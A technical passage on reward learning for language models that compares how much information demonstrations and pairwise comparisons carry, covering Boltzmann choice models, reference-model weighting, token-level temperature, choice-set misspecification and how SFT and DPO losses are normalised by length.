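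A low β makes either text in a comparison almost equally likely to be preferred, whatever the rewards are, which brings the comparison close to the ceiling. In the ±1 example, where the reward is θ times the sum of $T$ positions, a low β has the same effect on the ratio of information as a small θ. With $T = 100$, the sum for a text with every position right is 200 more than the sum for a text with every position wrong. At θ = 0, a comparison of these two texts has an information of 10,000, against 100 for a demonstration.

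As θ grows, the match between the extreme texts quickly becomes one-sided, and by θ = 0.030 a comparison of them is no better than a demonstration. Texts that are closer together then do better. A pair whose sums differ by $D$ has information

$$I_{\text{pair}} = \frac{D^2}{4}\, \mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\theta D}{2}\right)$$

A comparison gives the most information about $\theta$ when $\theta D$ is about 2.4, where the judge picks the better text 92% of the time. The information is then about $0.44/\theta^2$, provided the texts are long enough for their sums to differ by that much. Comparing two texts with equal sums gives no information about $\theta$.

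| θ | Positions a writer gets right | Information, demonstration | Information, best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.03 | 51.5% | 100 | 488 |
| 0.066 | 53.3% | 100 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 99 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 79 | 1.7 |

The best comparison is more informative than a demonstration only when θ is below about 0.066. At that level, writers get about 53 decisions in 100 right, and few developers would pay for such demonstrations. For long texts of T positions, the threshold is about $0.66/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.021 for a thousand positions. If the only unknown is how strongly the reward favours better texts, a competent writer's demonstration is more informative than any single comparison.

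### Trade-offs between equally good texts

A developer mostly wants to know how particular features compare, rather than a single overall strength. Suppose two of the hundred positions in the email to the professor are the apology and the new date for the assignment, and the developer wants to know which matters more. The apology has weight $\theta + \delta$ and the date has weight $\theta - \delta$, where $\theta$ is known and $\delta$ is unknown, with a true value of zero. The other 98 positions have weight $\theta$.

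The texts that differ most with respect to δ are one that apologises but names no date and one that names a date but doesn't apologise. If they are otherwise identical, they have the same reward, so each is equally likely to be preferred at every θ. The comparison therefore reaches Popoviciu's upper bound, 4 here, even when β is not low.

| θ | Information about δ, demonstration | Random comparison | Apology against date |
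|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.22 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.058 | 4.0 |

At θ = 3, the chosen comparison gives about 200 times as much information as a demonstration. A writer this good apologises and names a date in nearly every email, so the emails don't show which of the two the writer would give up first, but a judge's choice between two flawed emails does. Above a θ of about 2.4, where writers get 99% of the positions right, even random comparisons give more information about the trade-off than demonstrations do.

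This is consistent with the finding that demonstrations do better than comparisons at high β in the gridworld. A person crossing the grid often has to step on some bad tiles to reach the goal, so even a perfect route can show which colours they mind least. In the ±1 example, however, the positions never conflict, so a perfect text gets all of them right.

The comparison of apology and date concerns only two weights, whereas one demonstration gives evidence about all hundred. A comparison can also cover all hundred if the two texts differ at every position, each right on the fifty where the other is wrong. If all the weights are equal and the developer picks the fifty at random each time, such a comparison has an average information of 2.0 about the trade-off between any two positions, compared with 1.6 for a demonstration at θ = 0.5. However, it gives no information about the overall strength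 of the reward, and the developer must already know roughly which texts are equally good, which is harder at the start of a project than at the end.

### Options with separate rewards

In the examples so far, a demonstration of one text gives evidence about many others because their rewards depend on the same weights. At the opposite extreme, each option has a separate reward, and learning about one gives no evidence about the rest.

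If 1,000 options are equally likely, a set of 1,000 demonstrations will include about two of any given pair, A and B. Each of these two gives as much information about which is better as one comparison of A and B, because writers and judges share the same β and so favor A over B with the same odds. The other 998 demonstrations don't help determine which of the two is better. If judges also compare A and B ten times, the comparisons outweigh the demonstrations five to one. If there is one demonstration of each option and judges prefer A in eight of the ten comparisons, the joint estimate is that A beats B in 9 cases out of 12, or 75%.

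Li and colleagues derive a formula for the general case, assuming equal noise in both kinds of data. Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations and $n_i$ the number that show option $i$. Let $m_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$, and $w_{ij}$ the number that $i$ won. The jointly fitted probability of option $i$ is

$$\pi_i = \frac{n_i + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}}{n + \sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

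The fitted probabilities appear on both sides of the formula, so a computer has to solve for them jointly. In the denominator, the formula divides each comparison count by the total probability of the pair. For A and B that total is 0.002, so the ten comparisons add 5,000 to the denominator, while the 1,000 demonstrations add 1,000. A's probability is then 9/6,000 and B's is 3/6,000, which is again three to one. The pair's total is still 2 in 1,000, as it would be with the demonstrations alone, and the comparisons change only how that total is split between A and B.

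Li and colleagues conclude from this formula that comparisons will have a negligible effect on the joint fit when demonstrations greatly outnumber them. This holds in their example, which has only two options. Combining 100 evenly split demonstrations with ten comparisons that split six to four gives a joint estimate of 56/110, or 51%. The two options' probabilities sum to one, so a comparison counts as much as a demonstration. The conclusion can fail with a thousand options. In the example of A and B, demonstrations outnumber comparisons by a hundred to one, but the comparisons still determine the odds between the two.

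The division by $\pi_i + \pi_j$ matters most for options that people rarely produce. If two answers each have a probability of one in a million, a comparison between them counts as much as 500,000 demonstrations. Few data sets would contain a demonstration of either, so nearly all the information about their order comes from judges. Li and colleagues make a related argument about safety, that demonstrations alone can't precisely locate the boundary between permissible and impermissible actions.

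They also ran a simulation with 50 options in which the demonstrations covered only 45. Fitting to the demonstrations first gave the five missing options no probability, and later training on comparisons didn't restore it. Fitting to both kinds of data together avoided this problem. The simulation used 2,000 demonstrations and 245,000 comparisons, 200 for each pair of options, so it shows that comparisons can fill a gap in the demonstrations, but not that they would if there were equal numbers of each.

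Comparisons have the advantage only if the developer concentrates them on one pair. A thousand options form 499,500 pairs, and if the developer spread the comparisons over them at random, each comparison would give about half as much information as a demonstration.

### Demonstrations early, comparisons later

The value of either kind of feedback also changes as the reward becomes better known. Jeon and colleagues tested this on grids of 25 by 25 tiles, with a reward that weights each of three colour values. At every step, their algorithm requested either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever was expected to leave the smaller set of candidate rewards. They allowed ten queries per run and averaged the results over 50 true rewards.

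Demonstrations ruled out many candidate reward functions at first, but soon ruled out few more. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed the set further. The algorithm that could use both had lower regret (the reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one) than demonstrations alone, and needed fewer queries than comparisons alone. It chose demonstrations first and then comparisons, which is the usual order in practice.

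This experiment assumed that people never make mistakes (an infinite β), so each answer eliminated every candidate reward inconsistent with it. Once all remaining candidates have the same best route, a demonstration eliminates none of them. A comparison of two worse routes may still separate them, just as a choice between two flawed emails reveals a trade-off that a perfect email does not.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude differently from their own grid experiment, warning against always starting with demonstrations. The two findings are compatible. If people's responses are noisy, a good comparison may be the better query from the start, while if they are reliable, demonstrations are better at first and comparisons are better later. Both experiments used small grids and rewards with three or four weights, so they don't show when comparisons would become the better query for a language model,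 whose reward depends on far more.

### When demonstrations swamp comparisons

In the ±1 example with 100 positions and θ = 0.5, one demonstration had as much information as 120 random comparisons. That ratio depends on conditions that a real data set may not meet.

Demonstrations help predict the rewards of other texts only if those texts share reward parameters with the demonstrated ones. A neural reward model shares its parameters across all texts, but a demonstration is more informative about some texts than others. From a thousand demonstrations of polite emails, the model may learn a lot about how to apologise and almost nothing about which of two rude replies is worse.

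The rewards must also be spread widely enough to saturate most comparisons. At θ = 0, the ratio is only 2. The spread must come from many small decisions that a writer could plausibly get wrong.

Finally, a demonstration's advantage shrinks or reverses when the pairs are chosen to answer the question. A demonstration gives 120 times as much information as a comparison of a random pair, but only 47 times as much as a comparison of the best available pair. On the trade-off between the apology and the date, a demonstration gives about 7 times as much as a random pair, but the chosen pair gives 2.5 times as much as a demonstration. Labels on whatever answers a model produces are probably closer to the random case, although two answers from one model to the same prompt may well be closer in reward than two random texts, and so less saturated.

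## What a writer chose among: all strings, plausible texts or one token at a time

In the calculations so far, the writer chose among all possible texts, and only the reward could make one text less likely than another. A person writing to a professor considers a handful of openings, all in more or less correct English, and never thinks of most of the $10^{1000}$ strings of 200 tokens. Work on language models describes the same demonstration in two other ways. One weights each text by its probability under a reference model, and the other splits the choice of a text into a series of choices between tokens.

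### Weighting texts by a reference model

With a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the probability of a demonstration becomes

$$P(y \text{ written}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(\beta\, r(y))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, \exp(\beta\, r(y'))$$

This is again the solution of the KL-penalised training problem, with $\beta$ in place of $1/\kappa$. If the reference model gives all texts the same probability, that probability cancels, leaving the equal-weight formula.

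A real reference model gives nearly all strings a negligible probability, so the number of strings is a poor measure of how many options a writer has. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define the effective number of options as the exponential of the entropy, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. With an entropy of 1 nat per token, a reference model has an effective choice set of $e^{200}$ texts of 200 tokens, or about $10^{87}$, compared with $e^{2303}$ when all strings count equally.

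Training shrinks this set further. Yang and colleagues sampled stories from successive versions of one openly released model. The effective number of next tokens averaged 4.05 before fine-tuning, 2.35 after SFT and 2.17 after DPO. Over 200 tokens, these averages give roughly $e^{280}$, $e^{171}$ and $e^{155}$ texts. The true numbers are probably higher, because the sampling left out the least likely tokens at each step.

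The weighting also changes what the partition function measures. When all strings count equally and the reward is zero everywhere, $\log Z$ is 2,303. With a reference model it is 0, because $Z$ is now the average of $\exp(\beta\, r)$ over texts from that model. The loss on a demonstration splits into

$$-\log P(y) = -\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \beta\, r(y) + \log Z$$

The first term contains no reward parameters, so, like the number of fonts, it adds to the loss without affecting the fit.

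Without a reference model, the reward has to account for the language as well as the writer's preferences. Suppose $e^{200}$ of the $e^{2303}$ strings are sensible emails and the rest are gibberish. For the writer to produce a sensible email even half the time, the scaled reward $\beta\, r$ of a sensible email must exceed that of gibberish by 2,103, or about 10.5 per token.

The same problem arises between two sensible emails. Suppose a model trained on demonstrations gives one a log-probability of −190 and the other, which uses rarer words, −210. If all strings count equally, the scaled reward is the log-probability plus a constant, so the gap is 20, and a judge with the same $\beta$ would prefer the first email by odds of 485 million to one. If strings are instead weighted by a reference model that also gives the emails −190 and −210, the reward gap is zero and the judge is undecided. The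 weighting keeps the difference in wording from widening the spread of rewards and causing spurious saturation.

Writers and judges can also disagree under this description even with the same $\beta$. Suppose the curt email is ten times as probable as the polite one under the reference model, but its reward is one unit lower. At $\beta = 1$, a writer produces the curt email 3.7 times as often as the polite one, but a judge who sees both prefers the polite one 73% of the time.

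Replacing the raw number with the effective number as a measure of influence would be a mistake, though, because a demonstration's information can differ between reference models with the same entropy. In the ±1 example with 100 positions and $\theta = 0.5$, a demonstration has an information of 79 when all texts are weighted equally. If the reference model picks the better option at each position 73% of the time, its entropy is 58 nats and the demonstration's information falls to 42, because reference and reward together make the writer's choices more predictable. If the reference model picks the *worse* option 73% of the time, its entropy is still 58 nats, but the information rises to 100 because reference and reward cancel, making the writer equally likely to choose either option.

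### One choice of a text or many choices of a token

People type emails one word after another, and language models generate them one token at a time. This suggests treating the writer as choosing among 100,000 tokens at each of 200 steps, rather than choosing once among all 200-token strings. The two accounts give exactly the same likelihood if the writer values each token by what could follow it.

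For a beginning $h$ of a text, define the soft value $V(h)$ as the logarithm of the summed exponentiated rewards of all texts that start with $h$. For a finished text, $V$ is just $\beta\, r(y)$. For an unfinished one, the sum over all continuations groups by next token $v$:

$$V(h) = \log \sum_{v} \exp\big(V(hv)\big), \qquad P(v \mid h) = \exp\big(V(hv) - V(h)\big)$$

The second equation is a Boltzmann choice among tokens, with soft values as the rewards. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole text cancels every intermediate soft value, since each appears in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the last and first remain, so the product is $\exp(\beta\, r(y) - V(\text{start}))$. Since $V(\text{start})$ is the log-partition function over all texts, this is the original demonstration formula. A reference model can be included by multiplying each text's exponentiated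 reward by its probability under that model.

For example, a writer might choose among three emails. One begins with "Sorry" and has an exponentiated reward of 9. The other two begin with "Hello" and have 5.5 each. If the writer chooses a whole email at once, each "Hello" email has probability 5.5/20, or 0.275. If the writer chooses in steps, they first pick "Hello" with probability 11/20 and then pick either continuation with probability 1/2 each, which also gives 0.275.

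This result is older than large language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) equates the soft value with the log-partition function for agents in general. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) applies the same mathematics to text, where each action adds a token to the string. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole answer as one action because adding a given token to a given string always produces the same new string.

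The equivalence breaks down when chance events occur between the writer's choices. Suppose the demonstration is an exchange of emails in which a student either asks for an extension or hands the work in late without asking. The professor grants half of all requests. A granted request has a reward of 2, a refused request −2, and not asking 0. A student choosing step by step at $\beta = 1$ averages over the possible replies, gets an expected reward of 0 for both options, and asks half the time. If the student instead makes a Boltzmann choice among complete exchanges, each weighted by the probability of its reply, the probability of asking is 79%. That formula treats the student as having partly chosen the professor's answer. This problem does not arise when a single writer produces a single text.

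### Temperature at each token

The two accounts are easy to confuse when we change how careful the writer is. Doubling $\beta$, which sets the writer's care, squares the exponentiated reward of every complete text. Developers more often adjust a temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each possible next token and rescales the results to add up to one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe treating these two operations as the same as a common misconception.

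The three emails follow their counterexample, with slightly different numbers because theirs add up to only 0.9.

| Email | β = 1 | β = 2 for whole texts | Temperature 0.5 at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 45% | 57% | 40% |
| "Hello", first version | 27.5% | 21% | 30% |
| "Hello", second version | 27.5% | 21% | 30% |

A more careful writer sends the best email more often, but the token-level temperature makes it less common. "Hello" starts with a probability of 55% because two mediocre emails share it, and squaring 55% and 45% widens its lead. Squaring the weights of whole texts instead gives 81 for "Sorry" and 30.25 for each of the others, so "Sorry" outweighs the other two combined. Token-level temperature therefore describes an odd writer who chooses the current word at $\beta = 2$ but values it as though they would choose the remaining words at $\beta = 1$.

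*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) expresses the difference as a correction factor on each token, which depends on the token's possible continuations. The factor disappears at the last token, which has no continuations. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two distributions agree only if the product of the rescaling constants from all the steps is the same for every text. This is true in the example with 100 independent positions, because the rescaling at one position never depends on the others. In ordinary prose, how predictable the next word is depends on the words before it, so the product can differ between texts.

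With a reference model, there is another difference between doubling $\beta$ and setting the temperature to 0.5. Doubling $\beta$ squares the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but leaves the reference probabilities unchanged. If training has not yet moved the model away from its reference, the implied reward is the same for every text and doubling $\beta$ has no effect, whereas a temperature of 0.5 would still sharpen every choice of word.

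So a developer who believes that writers are more careful than judges can't express this by lowering the temperature inside the SFT loss. Expressing it correctly means scoring whole texts, which requires the partition function that normalising at each token avoids. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) draws this contrast for sequence models in general.

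### How much evidence 200 tokens provide

Splitting the choice of a text into 200 token choices leaves the likelihood unchanged, so it can't add evidence about what people value. A demonstration therefore doesn't provide 200 pieces of evidence just because it can be described as 200 choices and a comparison as one.

It does show where in the text the evidence lies. Let $\bar g(h)$ be the average reward gradient of the texts that the writer might still produce after the beginning $h$. Differentiating the token probability gives

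$$\nabla \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \beta\, \big(\bar g(y_{\le t}) - \bar g(y_{<t})\big)$$

A token provides evidence only to the extent that it changes the expected reward gradient of the finished text. When the model is right, these changes are uncorrelated across positions, so their variances add up to the variance of $g$ over whole texts, and the total is the same Fisher information as before:

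$$I = \beta^2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\bar g(y_{\le t}) - \bar g(y_{<t})\big)^2\Big] = \beta^2\, \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

Suppose a 200-token email contains 20 decisions that affect reward, such as whether to apologise. In each, the better option adds $\theta$ to the reward and the worse adds $-\theta$, with $\theta = 0.5$. The other 180 tokens only put those decisions into words. The email then carries Fisher information of 15.7 about $\theta$. Counting every token as a decision would give 157.

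Dependence between tokens can also increase the information. Suppose the 100 positions in the earlier example, whose rewards add up, are split into ten groups of ten, and the first position in each group determines the other nine. At $\theta = 0$ the information rises from 100 to 1,000, because each of the ten choices now affects the reward ten times as strongly. At $\theta = 0.5$ it falls from 79 to 0.18, because this larger effect on the reward leads the writer to get nearly every group right.

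This assumes that the model of the writer's choice captures the dependence between tokens. If it leaves out the writer's formal mood, which affects many tokens at once, it treats each affected token as fresh evidence. When the gradients of any two tokens have a correlation of $\rho$, a text of $T$ tokens is equivalent to only $T/(1 + (T-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, 200 tokens are equivalent to 9.6, and no text, however long, is equivalent to more than 10. Unlike a reward model with a few fixed features, a language model can infer the mood from the first sentence and avoid much of this double counting, because it conditions each token on the earlier ones.

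Much of a text's log-probability has little to do with values. Many strings share one meaning, and *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) describes how researchers detecting false statements by language models therefore measure a "semantic entropy" over meanings instead of strings. If the $e^{200}$ plausible emails expressed 20 equally likely messages, the choice of message would account for 3 nats and the wording for the other 197. Wording, correct facts and spelling can also matter to readers, but a writer who spells "deadline" correctly reveals almost nothing about how much an apology is worth.

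Recent measurements suggest that evaluators' judgements depend heavily on a few tokens, though none of these measurements tests human preference directly. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, asked a language model which of two answers was better and recorded its attention to each token as it gave its verdict. In preferred answers, which averaged 269 tokens, the top token received 12% of the attention on average, about 33 times an equal share. Many of the top tokens were judgement words such as "Yes" and "True". DPO weights every token equally. Training with these attention weights instead produced better results on standard tests of chat quality.

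However, attention is a doubtful measure of importance. In one model, the first token of an answer received 12.6% of the attention merely because it came first, before Huang and colleagues corrected for this effect.

*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) studies language-model agents playing the puzzle game Sokoban, where the reward comes from the game. On the tokens that named a move, the paper's measure of uncertainty about the next token had a correlation of 0.54 with the variation in reward across attempts. On the reasoning before the move, and on all tokens together, the correlation was indistinguishable from noise.

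Yang and colleagues provide evidence on style. They had an untuned 70-billion-parameter model draft answers, and a small tuned model supplied a single word whenever the large model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early in the answer, and afterwards the large model's effective number of options for the next token fell quickly. A few opening words apparently determine much of the rest, as in the grouped example.

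### Texts the writer never considered

The writer may also have chosen from different options than the developer assumes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because they never notice a cheaper, fuller one nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that people like flashy wrapping and high prices.

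They simulated such errors in four gridworlds containing lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own choice set, and a robot inferred the reward by assuming a different set. Regret here is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real set, so negative regret means the wrong assumption helped.

| Assumed set, compared with the real one | Where the best route is | Mean regret |
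|---|---|---|
| Smaller | In both sets | 0.04 |
| Larger | In both sets | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | In both sets | −0.001 |
| Larger | Only in the assumed set | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | Only in the assumed set | 2.06 |

When both sets contained the best route, assuming too small a set tended to make the robot overconfident, and assuming too large a set tended to make it underconfident. The high regret in the last row comes from cases where the demonstrated route was the worst in the robot's assumed set, so the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward. The same could happen with text if the assumed alternatives come from a model that writes better than the person did.

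Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed choice set. Their evidence is weak because each row averages 24 simulated cases, the median regret was zero in every row, and the apparent benefit of 0.04 is well within the noise. The better reason to assume a large set is that it usually contains something worse than the demonstration, which rules out the worst errors.

Assuming that the writer considered *all* texts takes this advice to its extreme, and it can favour a false reward when writers don't know something readers would value. Suppose the university allows any student a 48-hour extension, readers would value a mention of it at 2 units of reward, and none of the writers knows the rule. One candidate reward gives the mention its true value of 2, another gives it 0, and every possible email exists with and without the mention. At $\beta = 1$, leaving it out has a probability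 of 12% under the true reward and 50% under the false one. Ten demonstrations without the mention therefore shift the odds towards the false reward by a factor of 1.7 million. Judges who see both versions prefer the one with the mention 88% of the time, and undoing the shift takes about 44 of their comparisons on average.

A reference model can reduce this error if it represents what comes to a writer's mind. If only 5% of its emails mention the extension, the same ten demonstrations shift the odds by a factor of 16, and about nine comparisons cancel that shift. The opposite error is then possible, because if the writers knew the rule and deliberately left it out, the omission was strong evidence and the weighting discounts most of it.

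### Paraphrases

Even a complete list of texts can distort the inferred reward, because paraphrases, unlike the fonts in the earlier example, don't come in equal numbers. Suppose a detailed explanation of the delay has 1,000 possible wordings and a bare apology has 10, and writers send each kind of message half the time. If all wordings count equally, the Boltzmann model can match this only by giving the bare apology a reward higher by $\log 100$, or 4.6. A judge with the same $\beta$ should then prefer the bare apology 99% of the time. If judges are evenly split, their comparisons contradict the reward inferred from the demonstrations, even though writers and judges agree in favoring neither message.

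LESS, the alternative choice model that Bobu and colleagues tested on routes across a map, corrects for this by dividing each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options:

$$P(y) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(y))}{\sum_{y'} s(y, y')}$$

If the similarity $s$ is 1 between two wordings of the same message and 0 otherwise, the denominators are 1,000 and 10. Each message then counts once, and the fitted rewards are equal. A reference model has the same effect if it produces each kind of message half the time, since its probability is already divided among the wordings.

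Both remedies depend on getting the groups right. Bobu and colleagues use a similarity measure that decreases smoothly with the distance between two routes' features, and they choose how quickly it decreases from the data. Suitable features are harder to find for text. "I can submit it on Friday" and "I can't submit it on Friday" differ by two characters, while two polite refusals may not share a word. A measure based on spelling would group messages with opposite meanings, and one that is too broad would group the polite email with the curt one and erase the preference it was supposed to help find.

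In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each choice model, Bobu and colleagues found that inference with either LESS or the Boltzmann model was more accurate when that same model had generated the demonstrations. The correction helps only if writers choose a message first and its wording second, and the map study is weak evidence about whether they do.

### One correct answer out of many

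Paraphrases cause a worse problem when an answer can only be right or wrong. Joshi and colleagues consider questions with many correct answers and writers who always give one of them. They prove that maximum likelihood can fail even with only two candidate rewards and unlimited data.

Suppose 11 emails are acceptable under the true reward and 10 under a rival, with only one email on both lists. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the Boltzmann model spreads its probability evenly over all acceptable emails. But the writers, out of habit, always send the one email on both lists. That email has probability 1/11 under the true reward and 1/10 under the rival, so every demonstration favours the rival by a factor of 1.1. After 100 demonstrations the factor is about 13,800. A model that picks evenly from the rival's list produces an email that is acceptable under the true reward one time in ten.

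The failure comes from treating habit as evidence about value. The data record which acceptable email the writers happen to prefer sending, but the fit uses that preference to infer which other emails are unacceptable. If a reference model reflects the same habit, giving the common email 90% of its probability and splitting the rest equally among the other 19, the factor after 100 demonstrations is only 1.7.

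Maximum likelihood works when the fit considers a small set of candidate behaviours and one of them is how the writers actually write, habits included. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is a much stronger assumption than a small set of candidate rewards, because it requires a model of how particular people phrase things. They give a different learning rule that does not need this assumption. The number of demonstrations it requires grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards and does not depend on how many answers are correct. The rule only has to produce one good answer to each question, which is a narrower goal than fitting a reward.

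Comparisons don't have this weakness, because the judge can't give a habitual answer that isn't in the pair. If a judge who never errs compares an email found only on the true list with one found only on the rival's list, a single verdict rules out the rival, however many demonstrations had favoured it.

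## Summing or averaging over tokens

The log-likelihood of a demonstration is a sum over its tokens, but training code often divides that sum by a token count. This division may change nothing when demonstrations are the only data, but once a developer adds comparisons, the divisor determines how much weight each demonstration has relative to the comparisons. Common divisors cut that weight by a factor of several hundred.

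### Four ways to total the demonstration loss

Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the negative log-probability of token $t$ in demonstration $i$, $T_i$ the demonstration's length in tokens, and $B$ the number of demonstrations in a batch (the examples used in one training step). Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives three ways to divide the summed token losses in reinforcement learning, where the model generates the answers it is trained on. The same arithmetic applies to SFT, and a fourth option is to leave the sum undivided.

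| Rule | Loss for the batch | Weight, 50 tokens | Weight, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum per text | $\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Mean over all tokens | $\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t} \,/\, \sum_i T_i$ | 1/275 | 1/275 |
| Mean within each text | $\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$ | 1/50 | 1/500 |
| Fixed length, $L = 1{,}000$ | $\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\frac{1}{L}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$ | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |

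These are the data weights for a batch of two demonstrations, one of each length, trained alongside two comparisons. The comparison loss averages over pairs, and each comparison has a weight of 1 on this scale. Only the first rule gives the joint likelihood of the Boltzmann model, in which every observation has the same weight.

At 1 nat per token, the two demonstrations have losses of 50 and 500 when summed over tokens. Averaging within each text reduces both losses to 1, close to the 0.69 of an undecided comparison. Similar losses do not ensure that demonstrations and comparisons have equal influence, because in a weighted fit each source's influence on the estimate is proportional to its Fisher information multiplied by its data weight.

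The ±1 example shows how much the two measures differ. Here each position is one token, and we measure a demonstration's influence by the number of random comparisons of texts of the same length that would match it.

| θ | Tokens | Pull of a demonstration, summed | Pull, averaged within the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.8 | 0.78 |
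| 0.5 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3,400 | 3.4 |

At θ = 0.5, averaging happens to bring the two sources close to parity. The summed pull grows roughly as $T^{1.5}$, so after dividing by $T$ it grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. At θ = 0, the summed pull doesn't grow with length, so averaging leaves long demonstrations with almost no influence.

Averaging divides by the total number of tokens, including the many in real texts that reflect no decision about quality. The earlier 200-token email with 20 decisions has an information of 15.7 at θ = 0.5, about 16 times that of a comparison between two such emails whose decisions were made at random. Dividing by 200 reduces the 15.7 to 0.08.

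### A data weight is not a temperature

Dividing a log-likelihood by $T$ looks like lowering β by a factor of $T$, because both put $\beta/T$ in front of the reward. The difference is in the partition function. With a data weight of $1/T$, a demonstration contributes

$$\frac{1}{T}\log P_\beta(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\, r(y) - \frac{1}{T}\log \sum_{y'} \exp\big(\beta\, r(y')\big)$$

whereas with a rationality coefficient of $\beta/T$ it contributes

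$$\log P_{\beta/T}(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\, r(y) - \log \sum_{y'} \exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{T}\, r(y')\Big)$$

If every demonstration has length $T$ and there is no other data, the first objective is the ordinary log-likelihood times a positive constant, so the same reward maximizes both.

The second objective has a different maximum. Only the product of the coefficient and the reward matters, so if $\hat r$ is the best fit at $\beta$, then $T\hat r$ is the best fit at $\beta/T$. The writers' predicted behaviour is the same, but the rewards are $T$ times as large.

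Suppose writers choose between two 200-token emails, one polite and one curt, and 73 of 100 send the polite one. At β = 1, the fitted reward gap is the logarithm of 73/27, or 0.99. Weighting the data by 1/200 leaves the gap unchanged, but setting β to 1/200 raises it to 199. A judge with a β of 1 would then essentially never pick the curt email.

If we add 100 judges, 73 of whom also prefer the polite email, the joint fit with the data weight keeps the gap of 0.99 and correctly predicts that 73% of both writers and judges choose that email. If we instead wrongly set β to 1/200 for the writers, with 1 for the judges, the two sources conflict even though both groups chose the polite email at the same rate. The demonstrations alone give a gap of 199, and the comparisons alone give 0.99. The joint fit gives a gap of about 1 and predicts that writers send the polite email 50.1% of the time.

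The same distinction applies to the mismatch between the SFT and DPO losses, which at κ = 0.1 gives writers ten times the β of judges. Dividing the SFT loss by ten would reduce the influence of the demonstrations but leave the ratio between the two β values unchanged.

### Averaging within texts of different lengths

When text lengths vary, averaging over the tokens in each text can change the best fit, even without comparisons. Suppose half the writers send the same 50-token email and the other half send the same 500-token email. Maximum likelihood gives each email a probability of 50%. Averaging gives each copy of the short email ten times the weight of each copy of the long one. The best-fit probabilities are the weighted frequencies, so the short email gets 10/11, or about 91%.

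At β = 1, that corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 10$, or 2.3, in favour of the short email, but nothing in the writers' behaviour supports this gap. If judges were evenly split between the two emails, a developer might conclude that writers and judges want different things.

The other three rules avoid this bias as long as the same divisor applies to the whole data set, because every demonstration then has the same weight. The per-text mean introduces the bias at the first token where the two emails differ, because the model has to split probability between them there. A flexible enough model would still learn to finish the long email correctly after starting it.

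Lambert compares two generated answers of 4 and 7 tokens. Under the per-text mean, each token has a gradient of 0.25 in the shorter answer and 0.14 in the longer one. The other two rules give tokens in both answers the same gradient. SFT raises the probability of every demonstration token, so the bias favours short texts. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of tokens in bad answers, and the push on each token is weaker when the bad answer is long. Lambert therefore warns that, depending on its direction, the bias can make a model overthink or avoid strategies that need many tokens.

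Recent work in reinforcement learning tends to favour averaging over all tokens. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses this rule to train a model to choose between brief and long answers, because the per-text mean would weaken the gradients on the long mode, which handles the hardest problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) compared the two rules. Averaging over all tokens produced fewer loss spikes and faster convergence, and the per-text mean did slightly worse even when the researchers capped the size of each gradient. These results concern how smoothly a model trains on its own answers and don't show which rule gives the more accurate reward or the right balance between demonstrations and comparisons.

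### Dividing inside the sigmoid

For comparisons, the usual way to normalise by length is quite different. Length-normalised DPO divides each text's summed log-ratio by that text's own length before taking the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\kappa'}{T_w} \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\kappa'}{T_l} \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

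Here $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected texts. SimPO, a related method, also divides by length, but it uses the model's log-probabilities without a reference model and sets a target margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected texts.

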